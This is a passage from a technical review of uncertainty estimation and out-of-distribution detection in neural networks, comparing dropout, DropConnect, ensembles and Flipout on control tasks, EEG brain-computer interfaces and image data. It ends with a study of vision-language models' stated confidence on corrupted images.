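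The uncertainty is the standard deviation across repeated passes or ensemble members. It applies to the network's estimates of the future reward from each action in cartpole and Pong, and to the action itself in the pendulum task. The table gives mean AUCs over five trials, and also lists the altered value where it differs between methods.

| Altered quantity (normal value) | MC-Dropout | MC-DropConnect | Ensemble |
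|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole length 2 (0.5) | not reported | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| Cartpole, gravity (9.8) | 0.685 at 49 | 0.824 at 78.4 | 0.772 at 98 |
| Cartpole, cart mass (1) | 0.701 at 3 | 0.781 at 9 | not reported |
| Cartpole, force (10) | 0.712 at 2.5 | 0.791 at 1 | not reported |
| Pendulum, gravity 50 (10) | 0.661 | 0.586 | not reported |
| Pendulum, length (1) | 0.614 at 5 | 0.636 at 5 | 0.602 at 0.1 |
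| Pendulum, mass (1) | 0.684 at 5 | 0.596 at 5 | 0.573 at 0.05 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro name ensembles the best method for cartpole, based on a best run of 0.993 with a pole length of 2. DropConnect's best run on the same version was 0.987, and the means differ by only 0.003, with standard deviations of 0.064 for ensembles and 0.089 for DropConnect. The ensemble's mean also depends heavily on that one run, since the other four scored between 0.826 and 0.870. The ensemble's median is 0.864, below DropConnect's 0.888. These results are too close for five trials to show which method is better on cartpole.

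This is also the only altered version of cartpole on which two methods have results. DropConnect scored higher than MC-Dropout for gravity, cart mass and force, but in each case it was tested on a larger change from the normal value. Larger changes are presumably easier to detect, which gives DropConnect an advantage in these comparisons.

On the pendulum, MC-Dropout had the highest mean, 0.684, but this isn't directly comparable with the ensemble's mean, because the ensemble was tested on a much shorter or lighter pendulum and MC-Dropout on a longer or heavier one. Only MC-Dropout and DropConnect were tested on the same versions of the pendulum. MC-Dropout did better with altered gravity and mass, and DropConnect did slightly better with altered length. None of the results is good. In the run that Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro plot, MC-Dropout's uncertainty rose above the detection threshold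 midway through an episode with the normal pendulum, which would have raised a false alarm.

Any detector that judges one observation at a time is limited in these two tasks. In cartpole, the agent receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation speed of the pole, but not the pole's length or the strength of gravity. A pole that leans slightly to the left can produce the same four numbers in the normal task and in an altered one, and no uncertainty score can distinguish identical inputs. The pole then moves differently in the two tasks, so a detector that compared successive observations might do much better.

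Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suggest that the learning algorithm also affects detection, because the AUCs were lower for the pendulum, where they used a different algorithm. But the task changed too, and they say more experiments are needed.

Pong gives the fairest comparison, because both methods tested on it were given the same altered screens. There are no Pong results for MC-Dropout. The table again gives means over five trials.

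| Change to the screen | MC-DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mild | 0.681 | 0.635 |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 0.744 | 0.731 |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 0.815 | 0.825 |
| Black and white dots, mild | 0.691 | 0.652 |
| Black and white dots, medium | 0.756 | 0.759 |
| Black and white dots, strong | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| Motion blur, mild | 0.695 | 0.897 |
| Motion blur, medium | 0.668 | 0.859 |
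| Motion blur, strong | 0.665 | 0.834 |
| Pixelation, mild | 0.589 | 0.823 |
| Pixelation, strong | 0.558 | 0.634 |

("Mild" means the mildest level with results. They also defined weaker changes.)

Ensembles were far better than DropConnect at detecting motion blur, with a best run of 0.910 against 0.707, and better at detecting pixelation. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro write that ensembles won on every type of corruption, but ensembles led on both types of noise only at the strongest level. At the medium level each method led on one type, and at the mildest level DropConnect led by about 0.04 on both.

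Stronger noise was easier to detect, but stronger blur and pixelation were harder to detect. The ensemble's AUC for pixelation fell from 0.823 to 0.634 as the pixels got larger. This may be because heavy pixelation and blur remove the small, fast-moving ball, leaving a simpler picture for which the networks make similar predictions. If so, the detector gets worse as the agent loses the information it needs to play.

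The study also reports that ensembles gave the most consistent results. On Pong, the ensemble had exactly the same AUC for pixelation in all five trials, but the trials probably reused the same trained networks, because neither pixelation nor an ensemble's prediction involves randomness. If so, the small spread shows that the measurement is repeatable, but a newly trained ensemble might still give a different result.

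### Brain signals

A motor imagery brain-computer interface lets a person control a device, such as a wheelchair, by imagining movements. Electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), and a classifier predicts which movement the person imagined. If the person's mind wanders, the classifier still picks one of the movements it was trained on, and the wheelchair might turn when the person didn't intend it to. The interface would be safer if it detected the unfamiliar signal and did nothing.

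Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, imitated this situation by leaving one class out of training. Each of their three datasets has four classes, such as left hand, right hand, feet and tongue. They trained a network on three classes from one person, tested whether its uncertainty was higher for the fourth, and repeated this for every class and person. Signals from all four classes come from the same head and electrodes, so the detector can't rely on superficial differences like those between images of digits and images of clothes.

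They compared MC-Dropout with 50 passes, an ensemble of five and a plain network with four other detectors. Two of these, DUQ and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), also appear in the image studies. The other two are the energy score, which combines the network's class scores before they become probabilities, and the nearest-neighbour method, which measures the distance from an input's features to those of the training examples. The table gives median AUCs and uses the researchers' names for the datasets.

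| Method | BNCI2014 (9 people) | Schirrmeister2017 (12 people) | Stieger2021 (62 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Plain network | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Energy score | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| DUQ | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |

MC-Dropout did best on two datasets and was a close second on the third. Averaged over the datasets, its AUC was about 0.07 higher than the plain network's and 0.05 higher than the ensemble's, and both differences were statistically significant. The ensemble's 0.02 lead over the plain network was not statistically significant. Most of MC-Dropout's advantage comes from Schirrmeister2017, in which people moved instead of imagining movement, and Mulder and colleagues don't explain why it did so well there.

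DDU and DUQ were close to chance, although DDU had nearly matched a deep ensemble on CIFAR10 in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. DUQ may have been at a disadvantage, because Mulder and colleagues attached it to a network they had already trained, whereas its inventors train the two together. However, they also chose the settings for DUQ and the nearest-neighbour method using OOD examples from one person, whom they excluded from the test. The other methods were set up without such examples, and most of them still did better.

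Mulder and colleagues attribute the generally low AUCs to noise. EEG signals are weak, and a network's predictions are often uncertain even for familiar movements. With three classes, predictive entropy can't exceed 1.099 nats. If noise leaves the network with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for a familiar movement, the entropy is already 1.08, so an unfamiliar movement can score only slightly higher. In some of their runs, predictions were more uncertain for the familiar classes than for the unfamiliar ones.

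Mulder and colleagues also found that detection was better where the network classified the familiar movements more accurately. For MC-Dropout, the rank correlation was 0.56 on BNCI2014, 0.43 on Schirrmeister2017 and 0.83 on Stieger2021. DDU and DUQ showed no such link. They conclude that OOD detection will improve as classification does. That may be right, but some people produce clearer signals, which would help with both tasks and create the correlation by itself.

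Comparing the datasets also suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. The networks separated familiar classes best on Schirrmeister2017, with a classification AUC of 0.958, versus 0.912 on Stieger2021. Yet four of the seven methods, including the ensemble and the plain network, detected unfamiliar movements better on Stieger2021, by more than 0.1 each. Stieger2021 has 450 trials per class for each person and Schirrmeister2017 has 120, so the amount of training data may matter more here than how easy the classes are to tell apart.

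Detection also depended on which class was left out of training. On Stieger2021, rest and movements of both hands were easier to detect than movements of one hand. The signals for the left and right hand are roughly mirror images, so a network trained on one may give fairly low uncertainty for the other.

If noise hides unfamiliar inputs, a measure of epistemic uncertainty alone ought to work better than total entropy. An earlier study of the BNCI2014 data gives some reason to doubt this. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Cross-Subject Motor Imagery Classification*, Manivannan, de Jong and colleagues (2024) trained networks on eight people and tested them on the ninth. They used uncertainty to detect wrong predictions instead of unfamiliar classes, so their AUCs measure something different, but testing on a new person is a distribution shift that should raise epistemic uncertainty. A plain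 network's accuracy fell from 69% on familiar people to 56% on new ones.

For new people, an ensemble of ten detected its errors with an AUC of 0.674 using total entropy and 0.639 using mutual information, the epistemic measure. Mutual information did worse than total entropy for every method that provides it. Ensembles had the highest accuracy, 59%. Manivannan and colleagues also call them the best at estimating uncertainty for new people, but in their results MC-DropConnect scored slightly higher, at 0.685, and a plain network trained with DropConnect reached 0.682. With nine people and standard deviations of about 0.05, these differences mean little. DUQ came last again, at 0.653, though it had looked excellent on small sets of clothing images.

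## Why does uncertainty fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how should reliability be judged?

Mutual information may have done worse than total entropy on brain signals because networks don't cleanly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) compared four methods and found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates affect each other.

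### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

In a regression task, where the network predicts a number, each ensemble member or repeated pass i gives a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori combine M such predictions into one distribution with mean μ* = (1/M) Σᵢ μᵢ. Its variance is the average squared value minus the squared mean, and the average squared value under prediction i is σᵢ² + μᵢ². This gives

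σ*² = (1/M) Σᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ*²

σ*² = (1/M) Σᵢ σᵢ² + [(1/M) Σᵢ μᵢ² − μ*²]

The first term in the second line is the mean of the variances, which they take as the aleatoric uncertainty. The term in brackets is the variance of the means, which they take as the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two ensemble members predict means of 1 and 3, each with a variance of 0.5. The aleatoric part is the mean of the variances, 0.5. The epistemic part is the variance of the means, which is 1 because each mean lies 1 away from their average of 2. The total variance is their sum, 1.5.

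The algebra works for any set of predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that the first term measures noise. Each network learns its variance by minimizing

L = ½ log σ² + (μ − y)² / 2σ²

where y is the true value. For a given error, this loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. A network therefore reports any error it can't remove as noise, even if more training or more data would have removed it. This is one way for epistemic uncertainty to end up in the aleatoric estimate.

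To test the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained models on 1,000 points from the curve x sin(x), with x from 0 to 10 and noise that grows with x, then looked at predictions for x from 10 to 15. The true noise has a standard deviation about 50% larger at 15 than at 10, but ensembles and Flipout gave a constant aleatoric estimate beyond 10. I wouldn't expect much better, since the training data doesn't determine the noise beyond 10, but the result shows that the aleatoric estimate is unreliable for unfamiliar inputs.

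Epistemic uncertainty should rise for inputs beyond 10, outside the training range. For ensembles, whether it did depended on the loss. It stayed fairly low with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) but increased with β-NLL, a variant that gives more weight to points with a high predicted variance. MC-Dropout and MC-DropConnect produced too much epistemic uncertainty inside the training range.

For classification, the network predicts a mean and a variance for each logit, or raw class score. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori compute epistemic entropy by drawing 100 sets of logits around the average means, using only the epistemic variance, and taking the entropy of the resulting average probabilities. They compute aleatoric entropy the same way, but with the aleatoric variance. The two entropies overlap by construction because both calculations start from the same average means. If these means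 are equal for all classes, both entropies are at their maximum, even when the ensemble members agree exactly and the epistemic variance is zero.

They applied this to FER+, a dataset in which ten people labelled each photographed face with one of eight emotions. Ensembles were the most accurate, at 77.8%, and Flipout the least, at 70.1%. They judged the quality of the split, which accuracy doesn't measure, by inspecting the five test images with the most ambiguous labels. Flipout gave zero epistemic entropy for all five, including faces that it misclassified. Five images are a small sample, and an ambiguous face could have low epistemic uncertainty. But Flipout evidently had more to learn, since it was nearly 8 points less accurate than an ensemble trained on the same data, so an epistemic entropy of exactly zero is suspicious.

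### Why Flipout showed no epistemic uncertainty

The 2022 study is inconsistent about Flipout. It ranks Flipout with ensembles among the best methods for epistemic uncertainty in regression, but reports in its discussion that Flipout produces almost no epistemic uncertainty in either task. Both judgments come from inspecting plots.

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori attribute the zeros to Flipout's strong variance reduction. This seems unlikely, because Flipout reduces the variance of the learning signal during training and doesn't narrow the distribution each weight is drawn from. A simpler explanation is that they disabled the prior, as in the low-shot study. The weight distributions could then shrink until repeated passes gave nearly the same answer and the variance of the means fell to almost zero.

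Later results from Flipout with a prior support this explanation. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They varied epistemic uncertainty by training networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, and aleatoric uncertainty by randomly swapping training labels. In each experiment, the estimate of the uncertainty being varied should have a correlation of 1 with the loss of accuracy, and the other estimate should have a correlation of 0. Their uncertainty disentanglement error is the average distance of the measured correlations from these four ideal values, so a perfect score is zero.

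The table gives the average error over two image datasets, a wine-measurement dataset and a brain-signal dataset. "Gaussian logits" is the split from the 2022 study. The information-theoretic split uses mutual information as the epistemic part and the average entropy of the individual predictions as the aleatoric part.

| Method | Gaussian logits | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 |
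| MC-DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.590 | 0.434 |

With a prior, Flipout had the lowest average error under both splits, including the one under which it had shown no epistemic uncertainty in 2022. De Jong and colleagues also used different networks and trained Flipout for five times as many passes as the other methods, so the prior may not be the only reason for the change. Still, the results suggest that Flipout itself didn't cause the lack of epistemic uncertainty in 2022.

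De Jong and colleagues name ensembles with the information-theoretic split as the best combination, although ensembles didn't have the lowest error on any of these four datasets. On ImageNet, ensembles had an error of 0.248, but the study tested no other uncertainty method there.

### Can a classifier separate them at all?

No method fully separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. On ImageNet, the ensemble's epistemic estimate was almost uncorrelated with label noise, at 0.015. Its aleatoric estimate should have been uncorrelated with the size of the training set, but the correlation was 0.947 in absolute value. On the smaller image datasets, aleatoric estimates generally rose as the training set grew, probably because a network that has memorized a few images makes confident predictions on nearly every input.

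The information-theoretic split is also limited because its aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to the total entropy, which has a fixed maximum. If every ensemble member gives all classes the same probability, the aleatoric part reaches that maximum and the epistemic part must be zero, however unfamiliar the input is.

De Jong and colleagues also left one class out of training and used aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately to detect it. They expected aleatoric uncertainty to do no better than chance. But with ensembles and the information-theoretic split, its AUC was 0.689 on CIFAR10 and 0.780 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.701 and 0.787 for epistemic uncertainty. With Flipout, aleatoric uncertainty did better than epistemic uncertainty on both datasets. They suspect that feature collapse explains these results. A good OOD detection score therefore isn't evidence that a method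 has isolated epistemic uncertainty.

### The 2021 argument for epistemic uncertainty

These results bear on a recommendation that Valdenegro-Toro made in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, a year before the study with Saromo Mori. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Vision systems in use meet inputs unlike their training data.
2. The confidence of an ordinary network doesn't reveal these inputs.
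3. Epistemic uncertainty does reveal them.
4. So vision applications should use only methods that produce calibrated epistemic uncertainty, and their developers should test them on OOD data.

Valdenegro-Toro supported it with a survey of 16 applications, including cancer screening, fruit-picking robots, pedestrian tracking and autonomous driving. Fifteen used no uncertainty method, though a few produced uncalibrated probabilities. One of the fifteen was an emotion classifier that Valdenegro-Toro had helped develop. The exception was a breast cancer detector with an ensemble of three networks, but its developers used the ensemble to improve performance and ignored disagreement between the networks. Valdenegro-Toro chose the applications for their popularity and social importance, so the survey illustrates a gap but can't show how common it was.

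The survey also lists probabilistic versions of six standard vision methods. Four of the methods had a version that estimates epistemic uncertainty. The versions listed for the other two, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, estimate only aleatoric uncertainty, so developers using those methods would have had to build their own versions to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

That deployed systems meet unfamiliar inputs is hard to dispute. The sonar pipeline detector that failed on a new survey is a good example.

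Ordinary class confidence contains useful information for detecting OOD inputs, but not enough to rely on. Valdenegro-Toro goes too far in citing Hendrycks and Gimpel for the statement that class confidences can't detect misclassified or OOD examples, since Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed maximum probability as a baseline for doing exactly that. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this baseline remains competitive with more elaborate scores. But when they tested it on 14 models with ImageNet as the ID data, a threshold set to accept 95% of ID images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average.

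The weakest step in the argument is the claim that epistemic uncertainty reveals unfamiliar inputs. In 2021, Valdenegro-Toro illustrated it with an ensemble whose variance grew outside the training range of a sine curve. The 2022 test on a similar curve was less encouraging because the result depended on the loss. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives another counterexample, in which six ensemble members extrapolated a periodic function and disagreed by only about a quarter of their error.

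Valdenegro-Toro lists as an open challenge that methods with good epistemic estimates can still fail on OOD inputs. Some of these methods still detect some unfamiliar inputs better than a plain network does. Hofman and colleagues found a clear advantage for ensembles on far OOD images with ImageNet, but not when they tested which predictions a classifier should withhold. Their results are a reason to try an ensemble, but not to require an epistemic method in every application.

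The paper's definition of overconfidence doesn't support its argument. It counts a wrong prediction as overconfident if its confidence is higher than 1/C, where C is the number of classes. But the top class always has a probability of at least 1/C, and has exactly 1/C only when all classes are equally likely. With ten classes, a wrong answer given with 11% confidence counts as overconfident. The definition would include almost all the errors of even a perfectly calibrated classifier, such as the 40 wrong answers expected among 100 predictions made with 60% confidence. The paper also describes the usual comparison of average confidence with accuracy, which avoids this problem.

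### What counts as out of distribution?

The recommendation to test on OOD data is sensible, but no test set can cover every way an input might differ from the training data, so someone has to decide which differences matter. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, says that this should depend on the application, and that for most tasks an OOD input is one whose label is absent from the training data. A blurred photograph of a familiar object isn't OOD by that definition, although blur can easily cause an error.

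Even when researchers agree on a definition of OOD, they can easily misjudge which inputs meet it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a dataset of scanned documents that other researchers had used to test OOD detection. Some of those researchers treated receipts and business cards as OOD, but the training category "budget" contained receipts and "resume" contained business cards. The dataset's creators hadn't published definitions of the categories, so the researchers had no way to know this.

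Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a more dramatic case in another document benchmark, where a flaw in the test made uncertainty appear to fail. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the network had been trained on them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Its AUC for distinguishing memos from other documents was 0.326, well below chance. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUC rose to 0.911.

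### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits an input, while OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. They argue that better scores or larger models can't remove this mismatch.

Using uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images causes errors in both directions. Networks are uncertain about some in-distribution images because they are ambiguous, such as ImageNet photographs that show several objects. The AUC for separating these from OOD images was only about 0.6. Networks also make confident predictions on some OOD images. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks, because its training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog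 from a truck.

Measuring distance in feature space, as DUQ does, doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.537.

They also argue that epistemic uncertainty is in principle the wrong quantity for detecting OOD inputs. Unlimited in-distribution data would remove all uncertainty about a model's weights, and with it the epistemic uncertainty, but OOD inputs would still exist. In their experiment, a Bayesian last layer became worse at OOD detection as its training set grew.

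I think this argument is less general than it looks. Unlimited pictures of clothing would determine a network's predictions for clothing, but many settings of the weights could give those same predictions and still give different ones for digits. The experiment limits such differences because it trains only a linear layer on fixed features. In the low-shot study, where networks learned their features from scratch, OOD detection improved with more data for every method. However, that study used total uncertainty, so it doesn't show that the epistemic part improved.

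The best reply to Li and colleagues is that users mostly want to know whether a prediction is wrong, and the input's origin matters only as a clue. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes this case. If the purpose is to catch a classifier's errors, researchers should test whether a score catches them under many kinds of distribution shift, rather than whether it detects the shift. Uncertainty about the label is then the right thing to measure.

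Detecting OOD inputs and avoiding errors conflict in practice. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a perfect OOD detector would reject unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies correctly and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) derives the best rejection rule for each goal. To avoid errors, a classifier should reject inputs whose most likely class has a low probability. To detect OOD inputs, it should reject those that are improbable under the ID distribution relative to the OOD one. The study found that methods designed for OOD detection often made it harder to separate correct from incorrect predictions on ID data.

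This reply answers only half of the objection. High uncertainty on an ambiguous in-distribution image is no longer a fault if the network is likely to misclassify it, because rejecting the image is then reasonable. But confidently calling the dog a truck is an error by either standard. When an input belongs to a new class, every available answer is wrong, so an error detector has to detect new classes too. Judging models by their errors is a better test, but the network still lacks the information it needs to do this.

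### Stated confidence on corrupted images

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) come closer to this standard in *Know What You do Not Know*. They asked three vision-language models (GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus) to answer questions about images and state their confidence as a percentage. They then added noise, blur or JPEG compression to the images at five levels of severity. This tests whether confidence falls when accuracy does, without anyone having to decide which images are OOD.

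The models' confidence mostly didn't fall enough when images were corrupted. The models were generally overconfident, and their calibration error rose with the severity of the corruption, most consistently on a set of 29 deliberately difficult questions. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly answered with 95% confidence that the sheep had a tag on its ear. With moderate noise added to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

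In a counting task, the models gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true number 95% of the time, but usually fewer than 25% of them did. Their best guesses were often reasonably close, but the ranges around them were much too narrow.

GPT-4 Vision was the best calibrated of the three on the other questions. It also refused to answer more of the difficult ones, and the calibration error excludes refusals, so part of its lead may come from skipping questions it would have got wrong. The study covers more than 3,700 answers but only 78 questions, because each model received 16 versions of every image. All three models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models state their confidence.
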